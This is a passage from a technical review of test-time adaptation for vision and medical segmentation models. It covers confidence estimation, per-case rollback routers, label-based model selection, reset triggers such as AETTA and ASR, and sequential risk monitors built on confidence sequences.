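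Lowering confidence uniformly would not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that one network adapted with Tent to foggy images stayed overconfident, while another, EfficientNet-B0, stayed underconfident throughout the stream. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* also found that even a frozen model's calibration changed from one corruption to the next. Two groups of images had similar calibration errors, about 20%, but confidence was related to accuracy differently in each group.

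That paper's method, SICL, ignores the model's stated confidence and estimates the chance that an answer is right from its stability under changes of style. For each image it does the following:

1. Take the features from the network's first layer, and compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel. These mostly reflect style.
2. Make 20 variants by adding random noise to those means and standard deviations, with the amount of noise based on how much they vary across the batch.
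3. Run the variants through the rest of the network, and compute the share $\gamma_{\text{style}}$ that keep the original answer.
4. Distort the content instead, by adding noise to the normalised features while keeping the style, and compute the share $\gamma_{\text{content}}$ that still keep the answer.

The final confidence is

$$\gamma_{\text{style}}\,(1 - \gamma_{\text{content}})$$

If the answer stays "truck" for 18 of 20 style variants and 2 of 20 content distortions, the confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. A collapsed model that labels every input "deer" would keep its answer under every change, so its confidence would be 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The method needs the second factor because without it the collapsed model's confidence would be 1.

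Tests of SICL covered five adaptation methods, three networks and three sets of corrupted images. SICL had the lowest calibration error in 63 of 72 settings, and its error was on average 13.0 points lower than those of the four alternatives. Some of those alternatives were very poor, and against the best one in each group of tests, the advantage was 2.5 to 8.3 points. SICL's error still averaged 5.5% to 10.7%, so its confidence estimates are only approximate.

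SICL also runs up to 40 extra passes through most of the network for each image, although five style variants were enough to keep the average error below 10% in one test. It will probably also miss some mistakes that persist when the image's style changes. For example, changing the colours of a Waterbirds image does not remove the water, so a classifier that relies on the background may give the same wrong answer every time.

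### Comparing the frozen and adapted outputs

A system that keeps the frozen model can use its output to decide whether to deploy an adaptation. The study of heart scans by Wang and colleagues proposes a router that makes this decision case by case:

1. Outline the organ with the frozen network, apply one update step, and outline it again.
2. Compare the two outlines. Count the separate regions where they differ, and compute the share of voxels that changed.
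3. Use one of these measures to sort the case into low, medium or high risk, with cut-offs set beforehand on labelled cases.
4. For heart scans, give low-risk cases three update steps. Give medium-risk cases two steps, then shrink the change. For high-risk cases, return the frozen network's outline.

A single revision, such as moving one edge of the heart, tends to produce few regions of change. Many unrelated regions, which the team calls fragmentation, suggest that the update has made the network unstable. The team measured the rank correlation of fragmentation and other signals with harmful accepted area, the share of the edited area that adaptation made worse. The number of regions had a correlation of about 0.6 on both heart and prostate scans. Entropy had a correlation of only 0.03 on heart scans and 0.12 on prostate scans, so a confidence check would have been almost useless for predicting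 this kind of harm.

The router uses the share of changed voxels for heart scans and the number of regions for prostate scans. Its results were as follows:

| Method | Heart: Dice | Heart: harmful area | Prostate: Dice | Prostate: harmful area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 0.849 | 0 | 0.738 | 0 |
| Step count chosen on labelled cases | 0.850 | 0.164 | 0.752 | 0.242 |
| Three steps, least harmful in hindsight | 0.850 | 0.129 | 0.751 | 0.171 |
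| Router | 0.849 | 0.013 | 0.739 | 0.099 |

On heart scans, the router cut the harmful area from 0.129 to 0.013 with almost no change in overlap. The 130 cases it rolled back have zero harmful area by definition, but rolling back 130 of the 230 cases at random would leave an expected harmful area of about 0.056, so the router's choice of cases mattered. The share of cases that got worse fell from 58.7% with four steps to 20.0%, but the share that improved also fell, from 41.3% to 23.5%.

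The frozen network matches the router's Dice score on these scans and makes no harmful edits. The router is useful only because an operator doesn't know in advance that adaptation will bring no benefit. On street scenes, the same approach had a mean intersection over union 0.007 to 0.010 higher than the frozen network's in fog, rain and snow, but 0.0015 lower at night.

On prostate scans, the router's Dice score was 0.013 lower than that of adapting every case with a single step (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.025). Among the cases where the router kept the adaptation, more got worse than improved. It rolled back the cases that the frozen network handled worst, with a mean Dice of 0.578 compared with 0.869 for the rest. Those cases also had the most room to improve, so the router missed gains by rolling them back to avoid risk.

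The 90% reduction in harm on heart scans is probably too optimistic, because Wang and colleagues made some design choices after seeing results on the evaluation cases. When they applied the same design to a new set of prostate scans, changing only the cut-offs, harmful area fell by 39%, from 0.228 to 0.139. It fell by 42% on the original prostate scans, and they treat 39% to 42% as the fairer estimate.

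Even that estimate includes more than the signal's effect. On the new prostate scans, using the router's ranking to choose which cases to roll back worked no better than choosing the same proportion at random. With two other adaptation methods, random rollback achieved 69% to 86% of the reduction in harm. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adapting fewer cases, and fragmentation adds to it only on some data.

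### Trying competing corrections

In *HD-TTA*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) decide whether a case needs adaptation before attempting any. They took a network trained to outline adult gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and tested it on tumours in children and on meningiomas, which grow in the membranes around the brain. A "gatekeeper" flags a case if the predicted tumour has fewer than 300 voxels, or if more than 5% of it has a probability between 30% and 70%. All other cases keep their original outline.

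For a flagged case, the method keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts the output scores directly, trying two corrections. One trims scattered fragments and makes the outline more compact. The other expands the outline until it meets an edge in the image. The method uses the expanded version only if the average brightness of the added tissue is within about half a standard deviation of the average for the high-confidence tumour core. Otherwise it uses the trimmed version.

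| Method | Children: Dice | Children: boundary error | Children: precision | Meningioma: Dice | Meningioma: boundary error | Meningioma: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 86.5% | 8.2 mm | 82.9% | 12.8% | 73.5 mm | 13.8% |
| TCA | 87.4% | 6.4 mm | 84.6% | 13.3% | 71.0 mm | 15.4% |
| HD-TTA | 87.3% | 5.4 mm | 86.3% | 10.6% | 64.6 mm | 19.6% |

TCA, the strongest competing method, aligns feature statistics. Boundary error is the 95th percentile of the distances between the predicted and true outlines, and precision is the share of the predicted tumour that is actually tumour.

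HD-TTA had the lowest boundary error and highest precision on both sets, but its Dice score on meningiomas was lower than with no adaptation. Higher precision with a lower Dice score suggests that it missed more of the tumour, which may be the more dangerous error. No method came close to producing a usable outline of meningiomas, so the safe decision would have been not to use the network on them.

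The gatekeeper flagged 23.6% of the children's cases and 99.3% of the meningiomas. Removing it lowered Dice on the children's scans from 87.3% to 85.4%, because the method then trimmed outlines that were already good. Choosing between corrections gave the same average scores on those scans as always trimming. Always expanding raised the boundary error to 9.3 mm. The gatekeeper depends on the network's confidence, so it would pass a large outline unchanged if the network were confident but wrong.

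### Spending a few labels

PORTAL, a label-based controller by Zhang and colleagues, chooses among several sets of predictions for each batch, such as those from the frozen model and those made with recomputed normalisation statistics. All the predictions are fixed before any label arrives, so a single label is enough to check every set on the same image.

Labeling an image helps choose between two candidate models only if their predictions for it differ. PORTAL therefore groups images by the models' predictions, for example putting together all images that the frozen model classifies as a dog and the adapted model classifies as a horse. It labels images from the groups most likely to change which model it chooses, then applies that choice to other images in the batch.

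PORTAL stops buying labels when no rival can catch up. With one such group, suppose the evidence so far amounts to $n$ labels, $\alpha_j$ of which support the leader and $\alpha_a$ the rival. If $k$ more labels all favoured the rival, its lead would be

$$\frac{\alpha_a - \alpha_j + k}{n + k}$$

times the group's share of the batch. With 12 labels for the leader, 5 for the rival and 3 for other classes, six more labels would give at best (5 − 12 + 6)/26, which is still negative, so PORTAL stops. With eight labels left, the rival could still win. PORTAL can also stop when another label would cost more than the accuracy it could add. In one PACS test, these rules used about 86 labels, compared with 393 for continuing until the choice was statistically confident, and accuracy was the same.

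PORTAL helped most clearly in the PACS test with images grouped by class, where it reached 51.28% accuracy, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model and 22.58% for adapting every batch. On batches where adaptation hurt, the accuracy loss fell from 32.41 to 0.34 points.

Choosing when to apply a method can also make a harmful one useful. In a recorded PACS sequence, averaging over mirrored images lost 5.80 points when applied to every batch. Using three labels per batch to decide when to apply it turned that loss into a gain of 2.26 points. There is less to gain from selection when a fixed method already works well. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, PORTAL used about 612 labels to reach 79.26%, slightly below the 79.65% from using the best fixed method everywhere.

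A small number of labels often isn't enough to show which candidate is better. In one comparison between two similar outputs, 75 labels still left a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse one. More labels help only if they represent the batch, because biased labels can make a wrong choice more certain. Comparisons are normally more precise when the candidates make many of the same mistakes, but if the labels are biased, this precision also makes the wrong choice more certain.

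Old labels can mislead in the same way. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues reversed which candidate was right without changing any predictions. A version that relied on all past labels did not request new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Giving old labels less weight raised it to 67.66%. They recommend periodic label checks even when the choice appears settled.

### What each method needs in advance

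None of these methods can be switched on without preparation:

| Method | Choices before deployment | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| EATA's filter | Entropy and similarity thresholds | None in use, but labelled tests guided the thresholds |
| DeYO | Thresholds, and a way to destroy the relevant shape | None in use |
| MIRA | Sizes of disturbance to try, and rules for choosing among them | None in use |
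| SICL | Number of variants, and a network layer that captures style | None |
| Wang and colleagues' router | Measure of disagreement, cut-offs and actions | Labelled cases for the cut-offs |
| HD-TTA | Confidence and brightness thresholds, and assumptions about tumour shape | None from the new patients |
| PORTAL | Candidate predictions and a label budget | Representative labels throughout use |

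The router's cut-offs for heart scans came from only 20 labelled cases. When Wang and colleagues resampled those cases, a median of 15.2% of the evaluation cases moved to a different risk group. They say that a site with no labelled data is outside the router's scope.

An operator can also use the same labelled cases to check whether the router is likely to reduce accuracy, by running it on them and counting how many of the cases it keeps get better results and how many get worse ones. If more get worse results, as on the prostate scans, the site may do better with the frozen model or with a single update step for every case.

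## Resetting a model after adaptation has gone wrong

Filters and rollbacks miss some harmful updates, and in continual adaptation those updates stay in the weights. A reset removes them by returning some or all of the parameters to their frozen values. Maharana and colleagues define the standard continual setting as one without resets, but many methods fail on long streams if they are never reset. An operator has to decide when to reset and how much of the model to restore.

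### What a reset can and can't undo

A full reset removes accumulated drift by returning the weights exactly to those of the frozen model, but damage can remain in anything the system doesn't restore. This can include normalisation statistics, averaged teachers, stored inputs and momentum, which many training algorithms use to smooth their steps. With SAR's momentum of 0.9, each step includes 90% of the previous one. If the system restores the weights but keeps the momentum, the last step before the reset still contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 times its length to the following steps, moving the restored weights that far in the old direction.

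A reset also does not correct outputs the system has already given. Suppose it processes images in batches of 64, resets every 1,000 batches and collapses at batch 200. The collapsed model handles another 800 × 64 = 51,200 images before the reset. An operator who has kept those images can run them through the frozen model. That may help with scans nobody has read yet, but it can't undo actions already taken, such as a car braking.

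Full resets can also lower accuracy in the short term. On the hard level of CCC, Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's periodic resets. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and 40% lowered it, by 11.6 points. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points at first, and helped only by preventing a later collapse. After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports similar drops, and finds that a teacher that never changes performs about as well as periodic resets and doesn't require choosing a reset interval.

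### Choosing when to reset

The simplest method is to reset the model at fixed intervals. This needs no warning signal, so a misleading signal can't prevent a reset, but it ignores the state of the model. In one of Lim and colleagues' tests on the hard level of CCC, resetting ROID every 1,000 batches raised accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When they made the corruptions last for random lengths, the same resets lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%.

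SAR resets the model when a running average of its predictions' entropy falls below a small threshold. Niu and colleagues chose this trigger because a collapsed model gives nearly every input the same label with high confidence, and so with very low entropy. In their test with images ordered by class, the resets raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2%. All of that gain came from snow (19.7% to 49.1%) and frost (22.1% to 48.3%). The resets did not improve the accuracy of a group-normalised network. A model that is confident and correct also has low entropy, so low entropy alone does not show that a model has collapsed.

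A system can also reset the model when conditions change. This prevents one condition's errors from carrying over to the next, but it misses a collapse that happens while conditions stay the same.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak et al., 2024) estimates the model's accuracy and resets the model when the estimate falls. It runs each batch through the model ten more times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and counts how often the answers differ from the original. Suppose these randomised copies of the model call an image "truck" 80% of the time and "bus" 20% of the time, and such images are trucks 80% of the time and buses 20% of the time. A randomised copy is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomised copies also disagree with probability 0.32, so measuring how often they disagree gives the error rate without labels.

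This equality fails when the model becomes overconfident, because a collapsed model's copies all agree on the same wrong class. AETTA therefore raises its estimate when the predictions favour a few classes. With $d$ as the rate of disagreement, $E$ as the entropy of the batch's average prediction and $E_{\max}$ as its highest possible value, the estimate is

$$\text{error} \approx d \left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}$$

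If only 2% of the answers differ but $E$ is 30% of its maximum, the estimated error is 0.02 × 37 = 74%. The correction can mislead when a batch really contains mostly one class. It also fails if the copies agree completely, since the estimated error is then zero.

On long runs of changing corruptions, AETTA's accuracy estimates were wrong by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The reset rule applies when the five latest estimates are lower than the five before them, or when the estimated accuracy falls below a threshold such as 20%. The table shows how many points of accuracy different reset rules added to six adaptation methods. SoTTA learns only from confident inputs and balances them across classes.

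| Reset rule | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | RoTTA | SoTTA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every batch | +33.6 | +51.3 | −7.0 | +1.7 | −22.6 | −26.4 | +5.1 |
| Very low entropy | +24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| Known change of corruption | +38.9 | +22.2 | −3.3 | +1.5 | −7.6 | +0.7 | +8.7 |
| AETTA | +36.8 | +48.6 | −5.7 | +1.6 | −6.0 | −5.0 | +11.7 |

Resetting with AETTA gave the highest average accuracy, beating even a rule that knew exactly when the corruption changed. But the gains came almost entirely from Tent and EATA, two adaptation methods that were failing. For the other four methods, it lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. Adding these resets to a method that is already stable could therefore reduce its accuracy.

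### Drift tests on streams of a million images

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces RDumb's fixed interval with a statistical test. The system keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predictions' entropy $H$, and declares drift when

$$\frac{|H - \mu|}{\sigma} > k$$

With a mean of 2 nats, a standard deviation of 0.2 and $k$ = 2.5, an entropy of either 2.6 or 1.4 gives a score of 3 and triggers a reset. The lower value could mean that the model is collapsing or that the foggy weather has cleared. Another version of the test replaces entropy with the KL divergence between the model's current predictions and a reference based on its earlier ones.

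Mishra tested both versions on nine streams from the medium level of CCC, each with a million images. A full reset restores the weights and the optimiser's state. A soft reset moves the weights only part of the way back. The table gives accuracy for three speeds of change:

| Method | Fast | Medium | Slow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 15.8% | 17.2% | 17.5% | 16.8% |
| RDumb | 37.4% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
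| Entropy test, full reset | 43.1% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| KL test, full reset | 42.7% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Entropy test, soft reset | 40.2% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| KL test, soft reset | 43.4% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 41.7% |

With full resets, the tests beat RDumb by 2.6 and 2.1 points on average, less than the 3 to 5 points stated in the paper's conclusion. Most of the gain came at the fastest speed. Soft resets gave almost no improvement on average.

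Accuracy also varied with the threshold $k$. It was 43.5% with $k$ = 2, 44.2% with 2.5 and 42.8% with 3, and Mishra compared these values on the benchmark used for the main results. If entropy were normally distributed around a steady mean, a threshold of 2.5 would cause a reset by chance about once every 80 steps. Part of the improvement could therefore come from resetting more often rather than from detecting drift. Mishra doesn't report how many resets occurred.

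The test could also miss a slow decline, because the running mean falls along with the entropy. If each new value has a weight of 1% in the mean and entropy falls by 0.001 nats per step, the mean stays about 0.1 nats above the entropy. With a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the score is 0.5, far below the threshold.

### Restoring some of the weights

At every step, CoTTA gives each weight in the student network a 1% chance of being reset to its original value. After 69 steps, about half the weights have been reset at least once. On average, this has the same effect as ROID, which moves every weight 1% of the way back at each step, but CoTTA moves about 1% of the weights all the way back.

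Wang and colleagues, who designed CoTTA, found that random restoration lowered the method's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 17.4% to 16.2%. The benefit came mainly later in the stream. Restoration slightly raised the error on the second and third corruptions but lowered it from 13.6% to 10.6% on the twelfth. CoTTA also showed no meaningful decline on driving scenes that cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow, but that stream had only 16,000 images, and CoTTA collapsed in later tests on CCC. Random restoration resets weights at the same rate whether or not the model is failing, so fast enough drift can outpace it.

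Resetting selected layers is a different compromise. Earlier research on training with wrong labels found that the damage starts in the layers nearest the output, so the layers nearest the input may still hold useful knowledge. Lim and colleagues tested this on ROID, using their own trigger and varying the share of layers it reset, counting from the output:

| Layers reset | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
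|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49.3% | 40.0% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 20.8% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| 100% | 49.8% | 40.4% | 16.0% |
| Depends on severity | 51.2% | 42.4% | 21.4% |

Resetting half the layers every time worked nearly as well as choosing the share anew for each reset.

### Adaptive and Selective Reset

The severity-based rule in the last row is part of Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which Lim and colleagues published in March 2026. It processes each batch as follows:

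1. **Measure concentration.** Average the logits over the batch, convert the result into probabilities, and compute the negative of their entropy, $C_t$. With 1,000 classes, this ranges from −6.91, when the classes are perfectly balanced, to 0, when one class has all the probability.
2. **Compare it with the past.** Keep a running average $\bar C$ of this value, starting at −6.21. If $C_t$ is at or below the average, update the average and continue. If it is above, reset.
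3. **Choose the layers.** Reset a share $r = 0.5 + 20\,(C_t - \bar C)$ of the layers, starting from the output. An excess of 0.01 resets 70% of them, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets them all.
4. **Recover useful knowledge.** Pull important weights back towards their average values from before the reset.

Computing entropy from logits averaged over the batch helps distinguish a collapsed model from one that is merely confident. Suppose a model labels half the images "truck" and half "bus", each with 99% confidence. The entropy of each prediction is only 0.056 nats, but the average logits give a 50–50 split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the model labels every image "truck" with the same confidence, both entropies are 0.056 nats.

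For the recovery step, ASR keeps a plain average of each weight and its importance between resets. It uses a plain average because the most recent weights are the most likely to contain errors. At each reset, it adds these values to a longer-term record, with a weight of 10%. A penalty then pulls the weights towards the recorded values $\bar\theta_i$ in proportion to their importance $\bar F_i$:

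$$\lambda \sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2, \qquad \lambda = 5\phi^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of images on which the adapted and frozen models choose different classes. If they disagree on 80% of the images, $\lambda$ is 3.2. $\phi$ also slows changes to the running average $\bar C$.

The trigger will eventually reset even a healthy model. The running average can't rise between resets, because only values at or below its current level can update it. Suppose a healthy model's concentration stays near −6.55 and each new value has a weight of 0.5%. After about 380 batches, the average is within 0.05 of that level, and an ordinary fluctuation can trigger a reset. Lim and colleagues argue that such resets are usually useful, and allowing more of them improved accuracy in one test.

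ASR raised accuracy for every method they tested on the hard level of CCC:

| Method and network | No added resets | Every 1,000 batches | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA, ResNet-50 | 0.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| CMF, ResNet-50 | 0.9% | 15.0% | 21.0% |
| PeTTA, ResNet-50 | 6.0% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| ROID, ResNet-50 | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| ROID, vision transformer | 14.3% | 25.7% | 28.1% |

The headline improvement of 44% is relative, from 15.4% to 22.2%. On the easy and medium levels, ASR improved ROID by 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points. When four corruptions repeated 20 times, ROID with ASR improved from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last, while ROID with periodic resets stayed near 36%.

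Both the timing of resets and the choice of layers contributed to ASR's gains. On one hard stream, ROID scored 11.8% without ASR, 16.0% with ASR's timing but full resets, and 17.2% with ASR's choice of layers but resets at a fixed interval. The complete method scored 21.4%, and removing the recovery step lowered this to 20.2%. ASR also increased processing time from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds per batch. The team tuned ASR's settings on part of one of the nine hard streams, so the results on those streams may be slightly optimistic.

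### A medical example: sleep staging

*StableSleep*, the sleep-staging system mentioned earlier, shows how an entropy check and resets could work in medicine. It reads brain activity from a single pair of electrodes and labels every 30 seconds as wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement sleep or one of three other sleep stages. It adapts with Tent and has two safeguards:

- **The entropy gate** pauses updates when entropy is outside a set range. The upper limit is meant to exclude recordings with little usable signal, such as those disturbed by a loose electrode. The lower limit guards against sudden overconfidence.
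- **The reset** restores a saved snapshot when a drift criterion is met. The paper doesn't specify the criterion.

Because the snapshot averages adapted parameters, it can drift along with them. If each update had a weight of 1% in the average, parameters from after the drift began would make up half the snapshot within 69 updates. Resetting to a separate copy of the frozen parameters would avoid this, but the model would lose what it had learned about the patient.

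On recordings from new patients, the system was 67.0% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which counts each of the five stages equally, was only 39.9% (guessing would give 20%), so it did much better on common stages than on rare ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human scorers beyond chance, was 0.394, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These scores are for the whole system, so they can't show whether the safeguards made it safer. The paper says adaptation improved on the frozen model, but gives no scores for the frozen model or for versions without the gate or the reset. It also doesn't report how often either safeguard was triggered, or whether accuracy recovered afterwards. An eight-hour night contains only 960 thirty-second windows, so even good results over one night would be weak evidence about drift over months.

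### Early, late and repeated resets

An early reset discards useful adaptation, which explains why AETTA's resets hurt methods that were already stable. If a model resets every 250 batches and needs 214 to regain its earlier accuracy, it is below that accuracy 86% of the time.

A late reset leaves the damaged model in use for longer and can also corrupt what the system saves. Lim and colleagues delayed ASR's resets until concentration exceeded its running average by a set margin. With ETA on the repeating corruptions, a margin of 0.001 lowered mean accuracy from 36.9% to 36.3%, and a margin of 0.01 lowered it to 28.3%. The larger margin gave worse accuracy than ETA with no resets (35.9%) because the recovery step pulled the model back towards damaged weights.

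A reset can be worthwhile even when the frozen model is no better than the failing one, because adaptation starts again afterwards. In the 20-pass test on CIFAR-10, RoTTA was barely better than the frozen model by the sixth pass. But it had done far better on its first pass, starting from the frozen weights, so a reset at the sixth pass would probably have helped.

Resetting depends on the frozen model being good enough to learn from. On the hard level of CCC, a frozen ResNet-50 is right only 1.3% of the time. If the system reset whenever estimated accuracy fell below 20%, even an accurate estimate would immediately trigger another reset. The system could then reset after every batch and never adapt for long enough to improve. With a very small vision transformer, ROID scored 0.1% on the hard level, no better than guessing, whether it had no resets, periodic resets or ASR. When resets recur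 without recovery, the system should stop resetting and pass the work to a person or another model.

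## Alarms for rising error without labels

A risk monitor tracks the model's error rate along the stream and raises an alarm when the evidence shows that the rate has passed a set level. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen value, whereas the reset triggers described so far have no limit on how often they go off in a healthy model. After an alarm, an operator can reset the model, take it out of use or retrain it.

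### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if someone computes it once. Every further check on the growing data is another chance to be wrong. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, gives the chance of at least one false positive when researchers repeatedly compare two equally good treatments at the 5% level:

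| Number of checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm grows slowly because successive checks share most of their data, but it reaches 100% if the checks never stop. A monitor that checks after every batch would make about 117,000 checks in one run of the CCC benchmark.

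Dividing the 5% among the checks is a valid correction, but it makes the monitor slow to react. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tried giving half of the 5% to the first check, a quarter to the second, and so on. The resulting intervals stopped shrinking, however much data came in. By check $i$ the interval has to span about $\sqrt{i}$ times as many standard errors, which cancels the gain from having $i$ times as much data.

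### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it by the condition

$$\Pr(\theta_t \in \text{CI}_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\theta_t$ is the unknown quantity at step $t$. An ordinary interval satisfies this for one value of $t$ chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, an operator can look after every batch and stop whenever they like.

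The construction uses a quantity that cannot grow on average. Let $S_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ deviations from the true mean, and suppose these fluctuate no more than a normal variable with standard deviation 1. For any fixed $\lambda > 0$, define

$$M_t = \exp\!\left(\lambda S_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 t\right)$$

This starts at 1, and its expected next value is never above its current one. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So with probability at least 95%, the following is true at every step:

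$$\frac{S_t}{t} < \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda t} + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the sample mean is less than 0.080 above the true mean after 1,000 observations. This margin never falls below 0.05, but averaging $M_t$ over many values of $\lambda$ gives margins that shrink to zero. One formula by Howard and colleagues, for errors in both directions, is

$$\pm 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}$$

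After 1,000 observations, this gives a margin of 0.130 at the 95% level, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary interval. More refined versions are at most twice as wide as an ordinary interval across a very wide range of sample sizes.

### The test

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a risk monitor from confidence sequences for a fixed model whose correct labels arrive after its predictions. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended it to a model that keeps changing. If $p_0$ is the frozen model, $p_k$ the adapted model at step $k$ and $R_k(p_k)$ its risk on the data at that step, the running risk is

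$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k)$$

The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the frozen model's original risk by more than a tolerance:

$$H_0:\ \bar R_t \le R_0(p_0) + \epsilon_{\text{tol}} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 1$$

The monitor needs two bounds. An ordinary confidence interval, computed once from labelled source data (data from the original conditions), gives an upper bound $U$ on the original risk, which fails with probability at most $\alpha_{\text{source}}$. A confidence sequence gives a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk, and the chance that it is ever too high is at most $\alpha_{\text{test}}$. The alarm goes off when

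$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

If the null hypothesis is true, an alarm can be raised only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\alpha_{\text{source}} + \alpha_{\text{test}}$. Schirmer and colleagues used 2.5% and 17.5%, so up to one in five deployments where the null hypothesis is true could have a false alarm at some point.

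With labels, the guarantee holds under any shift in the data, as long as the loss is bounded and the inputs arrive independently. But consecutive frames from a camera are not independent, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that adaptation can strengthen the dependence between a monitor's scores.

Like any comparison with the old conditions, the test can't show whether adaptation or the shift caused a rise in error. The running risk also averages over the whole stream, which makes the monitor slow to notice a late failure. Suppose the original error is 12%, the tolerance is 10 percentage points, and the model runs at 12% error for 1,000 batches before jumping to 60%. After $n$ more batches, the running risk passes 22% when

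$$\frac{0.12 \times 1000 + 0.60\,n}{1000 + n} > 0.22$$

which takes 264 batches. If the failure came after 10,000 good batches, it would take 2,632. Even a monitor that knew every label could not raise a justified alarm sooner.

### Replacing labels with uncertainty

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) removed the need for labels when monitoring a deployed model that doesn't change. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors and tracked how many inputs had a high predicted error. The second model's predictions can be inaccurate, as long as they mostly rank large errors above small ones.

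Schirmer and colleagues use the adapted model's own uncertainty in place of the second model. For input $x$, the uncertainty is

$$u = 1 - \max_c p(x)_c$$

so a prediction of "truck" at 70% has an uncertainty of 0.3. The monitor flags an input if $u$ is above a threshold $\lambda_k$. The uncertainty doesn't have to equal the true chance of error, but it should usually be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones.

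Because adaptation changes the scale of the uncertainty, the monitor refits the threshold at every step:

1. Run the newly adapted model on a set of labelled source examples, 1,000 in the experiments.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong predictions it flags (TP), the wrong predictions it misses (FN) and the right predictions it flags (FP).
3. Choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FN + FP).
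4. Use that threshold on the current test batch.

If Tent halved every uncertainty, a fixed threshold of 0.4 would flag only inputs that scored above 0.8 before adaptation. The refitted threshold would fall to 0.2 and flag the same inputs as before.

Refitting takes a lot of computation. With test batches of 32 images, the model processes about 31 calibration images for every test image. Schirmer and colleagues report that 100 calibration images worked almost as well, with a slight delay on a gradually worsening stream. They also report little change in the upper bound $U$, which is surprising because they compute it with Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality's margin for $N$ examples is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2N)}$, so at their settings, cutting the calibration set to 100 images raises the margin from 4.3 to 13.6 percentage points.

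### From flagged inputs to a bound on error

Some flagged predictions are correct, so the flagged share alone can overstate the error. Write $z = 1$ for a wrong prediction and $z = 0$ for a right one. For this loss, called 0-1 loss, Assumption 1 in the paper becomes

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Pr(u_k > \lambda_k,\, z_k = 0) \;\le\; \Pr(u_0 > \lambda_0,\, z_0 = 0) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Pr(u_k \le \lambda_k,\, z_k = 1)$$

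The share of test inputs that are flagged even though the model predicts them correctly must be no larger than the same share on the source data plus the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong without being flagged. Amoukou and colleagues made a stricter assumption that omits the last share.

The lower bound follows from counting. The error rate equals the flagged share, minus the correct inputs that the monitor flagged, plus the wrong inputs that it missed. By Assumption 1, the last two terms together lower the total by no more than the false-positive share on the source data. Therefore

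$$\bar R_t \ge \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Pr(u_k > \lambda_k) - \Pr(u_0 > \lambda_0,\, z_0 = 0)$$

The monitor can estimate the first term from unlabelled test inputs and the second from labelled source data.

Proposition 1 in the paper covers any loss between 0 and a fixed maximum. It defines a loss as high if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and multiplies the whole bound by $\tau$. A corollary removes that factor for 0-1 loss, where the average loss is the share of wrong predictions.

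Suppose the monitor flags 35% of test inputs, and 5% of source inputs were correct but flagged. If Assumption 1 holds, the test error is at least 35 − 5 = 30%. With an original error of 12% and a tolerance of 10 points, the limit is 22%, so the bound is 8 points above it.

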